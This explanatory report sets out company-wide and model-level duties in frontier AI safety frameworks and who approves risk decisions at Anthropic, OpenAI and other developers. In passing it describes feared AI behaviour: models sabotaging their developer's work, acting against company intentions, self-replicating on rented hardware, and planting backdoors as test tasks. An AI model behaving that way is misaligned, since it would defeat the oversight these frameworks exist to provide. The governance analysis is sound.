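# Company-wide (entity-level) duties in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and codes of practice

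## Duties on models and duties on companies

A small number of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will look for severe risks in its AI and what it will do when it finds them. These risks include a model helping someone build biological weapons or sabotaging its developer's work. People usually describe the frameworks as rules about models, under which a company tests a model and adds safeguards if it turns out to be dangerous enough. The frameworks also contain promises about the company, such as keeping a particular officer in post or protecting staff who report a breach.

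An episode from February 2026 involved both duties on models and duties on companies. At the time, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), listed several capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards. A model would reach one of them, AI R&D-4, once it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic would then have to explain in writing how a model with goals of its own might cause harm and what the company had done about it. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

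Anthropic needed someone to make that judgment and a way for others to object to it. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force (2.2, from May 2025) committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously. Both arrangements predated Opus 4.6 and would have stayed in place even if the model had been harmless.

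### The documents

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier AI safety policy. It issued version 1.0 in September 2023 and had revised the text eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for cyber capability. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

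In the same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

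The American states came next. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in September 2025. New York and Illinois were still considering bills when *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field that June. Both have since legislated, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Company policies remain separate from these laws. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so readers have to look beyond the RSP to learn what the company owes under Californian law.

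Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so developers guard them closely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Internal use, or internal deployment, means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring of what the model does.

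### Trigger and content

Each duty in these documents has a trigger, which is the fact that brings it into force, and content, which is what the company must examine, build or change once the duty applies.

The distinction comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They were writing about statutes, and their words are "regulatory trigger" and "substance". They point out that a legislature can choose the two independently. A law might apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations of computing, which is a fact about a model, and then regulate that developer's governance procedures or its defences against disloyal staff, which are facts about the company. Or the trigger itself might be a fact about the company. Their sample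 wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing advanced AI. (They favour company triggers, for reasons that belong to the debate over what governments should regulate.)

Lawmakers and companies use the word "threshold" for different things. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value. The quantity may be the cost of training the model, the model's score on a test, the number of businesses that use it, or a property of the developer, such as its number of employees. A capability threshold in a company's framework is usually a description in words, and staff have to judge whether a model fits it. In version 3.4 of the RSP, for instance, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at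 no more than about five times the cost. The threshold can also be reached through a dramatic speed-up of AI progress that probably comes from automation. Anthropic reworked the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". So even a trigger that is entirely about a model can depend on the company's judgment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's distinction needs one adjustment to fit voluntary policies. The RSP covers Anthropic because Anthropic adopted it, not because a legislature decided it should. A company trigger in a voluntary framework is therefore an ongoing promise that applies from the day of adoption, regardless of what the company's models can do.

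A rough test for a duty's trigger is whether the duty would still apply if the developer had no model of the dangerous kind. A rough test for its content is what an inspector would look at to check compliance. The duty is model-level if she would look at a model's test results and behaviour, and entity-level, or company-wide, if she would look at the company's staff, offices, contracts and records. These names depend only on the duty's content, whatever its trigger.

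Put together, the two questions give four combinations, and Anthropic's policy has at some point contained all of them:

| | Content: models | Content: the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a fact about a model | Assess a model's capabilities against the thresholds before deploying it (Anthropic, version 2.2) | Meet a stricter security standard once a model reaches certain capability thresholds (Anthropic, October 2024) |
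| Trigger: being the company that made the promise | Publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones (Anthropic, version 3.4) | Keep a Responsible Scaling Officer in post (Anthropic, version 3.4) |

The top left is what most people have in mind when they think of a safety framework. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and assessed the model again. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so a model trained with three times the computation, by methods three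 times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute and would need a full assessment. Version 3.4 has a milder requirement of the same type. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it has to publish a risk analysis of that model.

The officer's job, at the bottom right, does involve models, since it includes approving decisions to develop or deploy them. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, ensures that the work gets enough resources, and handles reports that the company has broken its own rules. An inspector would check whether somebody holds the post and does these things, which requires no tests on Claude.

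The bottom left holds Anthropic's Risk Reports. They are due on a schedule, whether or not a new model is released, but they consist mostly of evidence about models: evaluation results, safeguards and the remaining risk for each model in scope. Such a report can also cover risks that testing a single model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biology knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very worrying alone, but they are dangerous when used together.

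### One clause, step by step

The security standard at the top right is the least intuitive of the four, so it is worth following through.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model's assessed capabilities triggered the duty to adopt stronger safeguards. One of the company's capability thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic harm. If Anthropic assessed a new model and could not rule out that it had this ability, the company had to raise its safeguards to a level called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level), which consisted of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. Without such a model, neither standard would have been required.

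In October 2024 Anthropic published a 17-item list of the security controls it planned to use to meet the standard. Some protect the model directly. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights must authenticate with a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. But only four of the 17 items mention model weights, and one of those is about planting fake weights to catch intruders. The others are about the company at large. Anthropic planned to buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers and allow only approved software to run on them. It also planned to sweep its offices for listening devices, start a programme against insider threats, and set up an Executive Risk Council to oversee security. Most of these measures would also affect employees in departments that never work with the dangerous model.

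The list would stay the same if the company replaced that model with another that had the same dangerous ability. So a fact about one model triggers the duty, but the duty itself covers the company's laptops, buildings and management, which is why the clause belongs at the top right.

The same threshold could also trigger the Deployment Standard, whose requirements mostly concern the model. Anthropic's plans for it consisted of access controls, automated filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, slower monitoring for misuse, and a procedure for patching newly found ways around the safeguards. One finding about one model could thus put a developer under a model-level duty and a company-wide duty on the same day. This happened, at least in outline, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

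Anthropic described the 2024 list as non-binding and noted that many of the measures were already in place, so the list is better evidence of what the company thought the standard involved than of what the threshold caused. In version 3.4, Anthropic's table of safeguards still includes the weapons threshold, but the corresponding commitment is to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections and keep them at least as robust over time. That reads much more like a standing duty. A redraft can turn a duty triggered by a threshold into a standing one without changing the security measures themselves.

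### Where the label "model-level" fits

Calling a safety framework "model-level" is often accurate about when its best-known duties begin, since they take effect when a developer assesses a model and finds that it has reached a threshold. But the duties themselves may apply to the company, as the security standard does, and in that case the label is wrong about their content.

For other clauses, the label also gives the wrong trigger. The governance section of version 3.4 has eight numbered commitments, all of which apply whether or not a model has reached a threshold. They include the officer's post, the process for reporting breaches, limits on contracts that would stop employees from criticising the company, and a third-party review of compliance roughly once a year.

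Some clauses concern both models and companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is mostly about models, but its part on models that might work against the company's intentions also covers how the company protects weights, monitors internal use and reviews a model before staff may use it. An inspector would have to look at both the models and these company practices. The trigger for a duty can also be mixed. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside safety researcher could not tell whether the conclusions hold. The first condition is a fact about a model, while the second depends on what the company chooses to publish.

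One set of promises in version 3.4 depends on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has built or will soon build a model that reaches the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress could end the duty without any change in Anthropic's model or organization.

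## What the first frameworks asked of the company, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's policy has included company-wide duties since its first version, which gave duties to a named member of staff and to the board of directors. OpenAI's first framework set up a safety committee and monthly reports to the board. Google DeepMind's first framework focused much more on the models themselves.

Newer versions have replaced all of these frameworks. Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024 and has since replaced that second version too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 replaced the beta version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has reached version 3.1.

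### July 2023: promises without thresholds

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made that July. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. None of the eight has the if-then structure of the later frameworks, in which a company promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model can do X.

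The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm they can get from it. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, among other things, and the companies would publish a report on every significant release. But they made no specific promise about what to do if they found that a new model could help someone build a weapon. They accepted only a general principle that products should be safe before public release.

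Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. So some of these duties depend on how powerful a model is compared with its rivals, not on whether it has any dangerous ability.

The security commitment also has this trigger, but its requirements concern the company. Each company would limit access to the weights of its unreleased models to people whose jobs required it, and would run a programme to detect insider threats. Other commitments do not depend on a particular model. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and to prioritise research on bias and privacy. No company promised to put anyone in charge of these commitments, to involve its board, or to let staff report a breach.

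### September 2023: Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of the RSP introduced AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The company put its models at ASL-2. A model would belong at ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic planned to test for this ability with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours each, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

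Anthropic would test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It designed the tests to trigger before a model reached the danger point, aiming for a buffer of six times the effective compute, so that a model would not pass that point between two tests. If a model triggered a test and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would put them in place and continue training. Otherwise, it would stop training and assess how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. Using an ASL-3 model, even inside the company, required further measures.

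Anthropic followed the levels with a list of eight procedural commitments, which it said "apply at all ASLs". Three of them bear on whether the company's duties took effect only once it had a dangerous model.

- **Responsible officer.** This duty applied immediately. A designated member of staff had to ensure that the company carried out its commitments, and to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The report had to note any deficiencies explicitly.
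- **Board approval.** This also applied immediately. Anthropic could change the policy only with the board's approval, after consulting the Trust.
- **Noncompliance reporting.** This one waited. Anthropic promised a reporting policy, with anonymous feedback, "as part of reaching ASL-3". In practice it set up an anonymous channel earlier than that, while all its models were still at ASL-2.

The other five duties concerned partners, procedures, money and information. Anthropic would check its contracts with distributors against the safety levels, document and test its safety procedures, and share test results with the board and, where possible, the public. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. An inspector would have to look at the company's accounts to see whether Anthropic was keeping that promise, because tests on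 Claude could not show it.

Security duties are harder to classify, because Anthropic attached them to its safety levels. At ASL-2 the company would review its suppliers' security, keep visitor logs at its offices, train every employee in information security and tie access to job roles. These measures formally depended on a model's level, since ASL-1 required nothing. But ASL-1 was for systems like a chess program or a 2018 language model, and Anthropic had passed that level before it wrote the policy. The measures therefore applied from the first day, as a standing promise would.

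### December 2023: OpenAI's beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has a more elaborate if-then core. OpenAI would score its models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. For example, a model scores "high" on weapons if it would enable anyone who has taken an introductory biology course to create a threat of this kind.

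OpenAI would give each model two scores in each category, one before safety measures and one after. For the first, staff would test the most dangerous version of the model they could make, including copies trained specifically for misuse. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safety measures was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

OpenAI's security duties depend on a model's risk score before safety measures are applied. If a model scores high on weapons but refusals and monitoring bring the score down to medium, OpenAI may release it but must also harden its own security, because a thief who copied the weights could get around those measures. Like Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, this duty is triggered by a model but concerns the company.

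The company's other duties applied regardless of any score. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report monthly to the leadership, the board and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee would assess the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designated, would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The committee would also call safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency.

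OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before, and he had returned within days. The blogger Zvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that recent events at the company were a reminder of how important it is to have decisions in the right hands. The beta gave the chief executive a lot of discretion. The leadership appointed the committee's members and chair, and OpenAI specified that the leadership could decide without the committee, which had no power to "filibuster". The beta had no channel for staff to report breaches and no protection for those who did.

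### May 2024: Google DeepMind and Seoul

Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a response to risks that might come with capabilities beyond those of present models. Under its if-then core, Google DeepMind would identify the capability levels at which a model could do severe harm, test its models for signs that they were approaching those levels, and apply mitigations when they did. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, divides the mitigations into security and deployment.

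These seven critical capability levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a model would reach the first autonomy level if it could independently acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Each level describes one ability. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, another commentary, notes that OpenAI's risk scores do the same, while Anthropic's safety levels are broader.

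Google DeepMind would test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer of at least sixfold. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase with a sixfold buffer, which left some margin if a test came late. Google DeepMind's minimum buffer left no margin because it was the same size as the interval between tests.

Later that month in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. That promise is a company-wide duty with a company trigger, since each signatory must publish a framework whatever its models can do. Companies that had already written frameworks could count them towards the promise, and Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its revised policy helped to satisfy both the Seoul and the White House commitments. In a February 2025 account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described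 its safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group as well as its work on models.

### October 2024: Anthropic's rewrite

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its conditional commitments but no longer left a model at ASL-2 by default until a test indicated otherwise, as it had under version 1.0. It had to argue, with evidence, that the model was far enough below each capability threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment. If the company could not meet the stronger standard at once, it could use interim measures that gave equivalent assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which standard it had missed.

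Most of the new company duties concerned staff. Employees could now report possible breaches anonymously to the officer, with no need to wait for ASL-3. Anthropic promised a policy that would protect them from retaliation and send reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid people to criticise a company, to keep employees or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year an outside reviewer would check whether the company had followed its procedures. (Anthropic restructured the policy again in version 3.0, in February 2026.)

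Other changes removed duties. Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and instead committed to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. It also stopped requiring the board to approve tests in advance, explaining in its changelog that its best tests changed too often for this.

### The company duties side by side

The table lists the duties in the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI texts whose content concerns the company, so they all belong in the right-hand column of the earlier two-by-two table. Duties in italics apply only when a particular fact about a model is true, and the others apply because the company made the promise.

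| Duty | White House, July 2023 | Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | absent | "a designated member of staff" | absent (the chief executive or a designee decides) | "maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| Safety committee | absent | absent | "a cross-functional advisory body" | absent |
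| Board's power | absent | policy changes need "approval by the board of directors" | board "may reverse a decision" | policy changes "approved by the Board of Directors" |
| Regular reports to the board | absent | "Each quarter", from the officer | "a monthly report" | officer will "regularly update" the board on noncompliance |
| Staff reports of breaches | absent | *a policy "as part of reaching ASL-3"* | absent | staff "may anonymously notify" the officer |
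| Non-retaliation | absent | absent | absent | "protect reporters from retaliation" |
| Limits on non-disparagement | absent | absent | absent | such a clause "will not preclude raising safety concerns" |
| Drills and emergency procedures | absent | "Document and test internal safety procedures" | "safety drills", at least yearly | "run exercises to ensure our readiness" |
| Preparing for a pause | absent | "manage our plans and finances" | absent | *"set expectations with internal stakeholders"* |
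| Outside review of the company's compliance | absent | absent | absent (outside auditors check model evaluations) | "commission a third-party review" |
| Security programme | *"robust insider threat detection program"* | *supplier, office and staff controls from ASL-2, stronger at ASL-3* | *"security is hardened" from "high" risk* | *supplier, office and staff controls from ASL-2, stronger at ASL-3* |

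Security is the only duty that all four texts share, and all four tie it to a model. In version 2.0 this link affects staffing, since Anthropic expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to do security or closely related work.

### Did the company duties give the thresholds their force?

These frameworks can be read as rules about models, with officers, committees and reports there to administer them. Another reading is that the thresholds would have had no force without those people and procedures.

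The companies' own descriptions support the administrative reading. Anthropic described the procedural commitments in version 1.0 as a way to ensure that it implemented the safety levels transparently. OpenAI wrote that its procedural commitments specified how it would carry out the framework's activities, and that a rise in any risk category would trigger them, although the monthly reports and the drills were plainly due anyway. Anthropic's officer would also have had little to do without the safety levels, since the job was to see that the company kept its commitments about them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, but in the same passage it described the policy as a series of "technical and organizational protocols".

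The second reading seems better given what happens when a model approaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives an example in which the Preparedness team reports that a new model has reached "high" risk in persuasion. The safety baselines take effect when the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. Strictly speaking, the trigger is a person's decision about a model, so the duties that determine who decides and who can overrule them are part of how the threshold works.

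Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, if a test triggered a pause in training and staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they could not simply resume. Anthropic first had to design new tests and amend the policy with the board's approval. This kept the people who wanted to continue training from loosening the limit themselves. The clause on finances also supported the promise to pause, which would mean little if the company could not afford to stop. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with an argued case, so more depended on the judgment of the two people who assessed it.

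How much force this had is unclear, since all of it came from inside the company. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four lapses, all in model testing. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which was arguably a breach. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. Anthropic itself judged the risk minimal and decided how to respond. It said it needed to track its compliance better, but it also doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer.

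At least one clause in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy fits neither reading. The limit on non-disparagement agreements covers safety concerns about Anthropic in general, so a former employee could rely on it to criticise something that no threshold covers. It would still be useful if Anthropic deleted every threshold from the policy.

Google DeepMind's framework came closest to being purely model-level. All three of its components start from what a model can do, and the company's part is mainly to run tests and apply mitigations, though some security mitigations would apply to the company as a whole. It was also the least settled of the frameworks. The announcement, which the Effective Altruism Forum carried as *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, describes it as exploratory and sets a target of early 2025 for full implementation. Google DeepMind meant it to complement Google's existing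 safety practices, so its narrow scope is weak evidence about how Google had organised itself.

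## Responsible officers, safety committees and boards

When a framework leaves a question to judgment, the result depends on who decides and who can reverse the decision. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive takes part in the final decision about a model. Anthropic also requires a second person's approval, while OpenAI answers to a committee of the nonprofit that controls it.

### How a decision moves through Anthropic

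Since February 2026, Anthropic has explained its main decisions about risk in its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, each report goes through four steps.

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or deployment that depends on it.
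4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board.

The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after Amodei and the officer have made it. But they also get the internal comments, so directors can read an expert's objection even if the two rejected it.

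Anthropic loosened the second step in 2026. In version 3.0 it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on the draft. In version 3.4 it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from the drafters' closest colleagues. Its changelog lists a change to the use of internal feedback in version 3.1, from April, and describes that revision as mostly clarification.

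Approving these decisions is one of the officer's six duties, which are worded identically in versions 3.0 and 3.4. The officer also reviews contracts, oversees the policy's implementation, handles staff reports of possible breaches, proposes changes to the policy, and makes judgment calls on what it means and how it applies.

The power to interpret the policy may matter as much as the power to approve. Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis when, for example, it determines that an internal model poses risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The policy leaves the officer to decide questions such as what "significantly" means.

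Because two people must approve a Risk Report, the officer could in principle block one by withholding approval. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

Anthropic has given the job to co-founders. Sam McCandlish held it during the policy's first year, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder can argue with the chief executive when a more junior employee might not dare to, but also has a lot of money at stake. Shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put each co-founder's holding at more than $20 billion.

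### When the board and the Trust must approve

The order changes if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to proceed. Such an argument justifies going ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that other developers' models already pose much of the danger. In that case, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

This argument deserves suspicion because every developer can make it at the same time by pointing to the others, while the total danger keeps rising. Anthropic's co-founders, unlike the trustees, also have a financial interest in finding it persuasive.

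GovAI describes the requirement as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but Anthropic's wording is narrower. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Trust become involved only if the argument plays a "major role". Anthropic could therefore rely on the argument to some extent, disclose this, and proceed with the approval of Amodei and the officer alone. The officer, who interprets the policy, would also have a large say in whether the role was major.

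### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders can ordinarily elect, remove and sue a company's directors, which pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public.

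Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow to a majority within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

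Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Its example of the Trust's role was ensuring that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risk instead of putting speed to market first.

The RSP initially gave the Trust a smaller part in individual decisions. Under version 3.0 Anthropic informed the trustees about Risk Reports, consulted them on changes to the policy and on the choice of outside reviewers, and needed their approval only in the marginal-risk case. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, added three powers, as Anthropic recorded in its update log:

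- The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one.
- Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers.
- Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, including on training, test results and safeguards.

These powers let the trustees get a second opinion from people whom Anthropic cannot choose alone, but the trustees cannot use them to delay a release while they wait for it. Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their views will normally arrive after Amodei and the officer have decided. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust review the report.

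The trustees therefore have the most influence through the board. When loops listed its seven seats on 7 October 2026, the Trust was entitled to fill four and had filled three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

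Because of the vacancy, the Trust's appointees were only three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie. If all three had wanted to stop a release that the other three supported, Amodei could have broken the tie to allow it, unless he had a conflict of interest. With a fourth director, the Trust's appointees could have outvoted the other three.

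As of October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither man is an Anthropic executive. The RSP's procedures give approval powers to the board as a whole, not to this committee.

At least three of the Trust's five original trustees have left. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano left within the first year. Anthropic later published a farewell from Zachary Robinson, who wrote that he was impressed by how far the commitment to safety had endured, though a parting statement on the company's own website is weak evidence that it had. Neil Buddy Shah, the original chair, still held that post in October 2026. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, when Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026),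 the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trustees.

### OpenAI's advisers and its outside committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. As in the beta version, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation but has no veto. Altman or someone he designates makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk.

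The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review management's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court over the change. Both made the committee part of the terms on which they let it proceed. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, set out these conditions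 in her statement of no objection:

- The committee remains part of the Foundation and oversees safety and security across the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

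On paper these terms go further than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against stockholders' interests, even on safety, and no committee at Anthropic has an express power to halt a release that the policy permits. OpenAI also cannot remove the conditions by redrafting its framework, as it began to do in August 2026. The main weakness of the terms is that the two boards overlap. At the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though Kolter was an exception.

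The conditions could also change. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, a scholar quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general to have the agreement modified.

OpenAI has had trouble keeping someone in charge of its preparedness team, which assesses its models. It moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, and it was advertising for a new head in December 2025.

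### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four developers' 2025 frameworks leave the decision with people inside the company. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework to version 3.1.

| Developer and text | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council | Review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
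| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A leadership team | Asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Receive the risk assessment with a recommendation and make the final decision on deployment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners" | Each takes responsibility for reducing a particular risk |

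Google DeepMind's councils spread the decision across several groups of managers, which makes it less likely that one person's enthusiasm will be enough to get a release approved. But these managers all answer to the same leadership. Microsoft's arrangement makes it clearer who is accountable, since a small number of executives make the final decision, but it offers less protection if those executives are in a hurry.

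### Releases that waited

Companies do hold models back, but it is much harder to find a case in which an officer or a committee made a reluctant chief executive do so.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reports that Amodei, replying to the critic Nathan Calvin, listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety. They included delaying Mythos, one of its most capable models, supporting California's SB 53, and aggressively filtering biology questions. Zvi accepts that these choices came at a substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes postpone a release, but because Amodei supported it, it doesn't show that anyone at the company could impose a delay on him.

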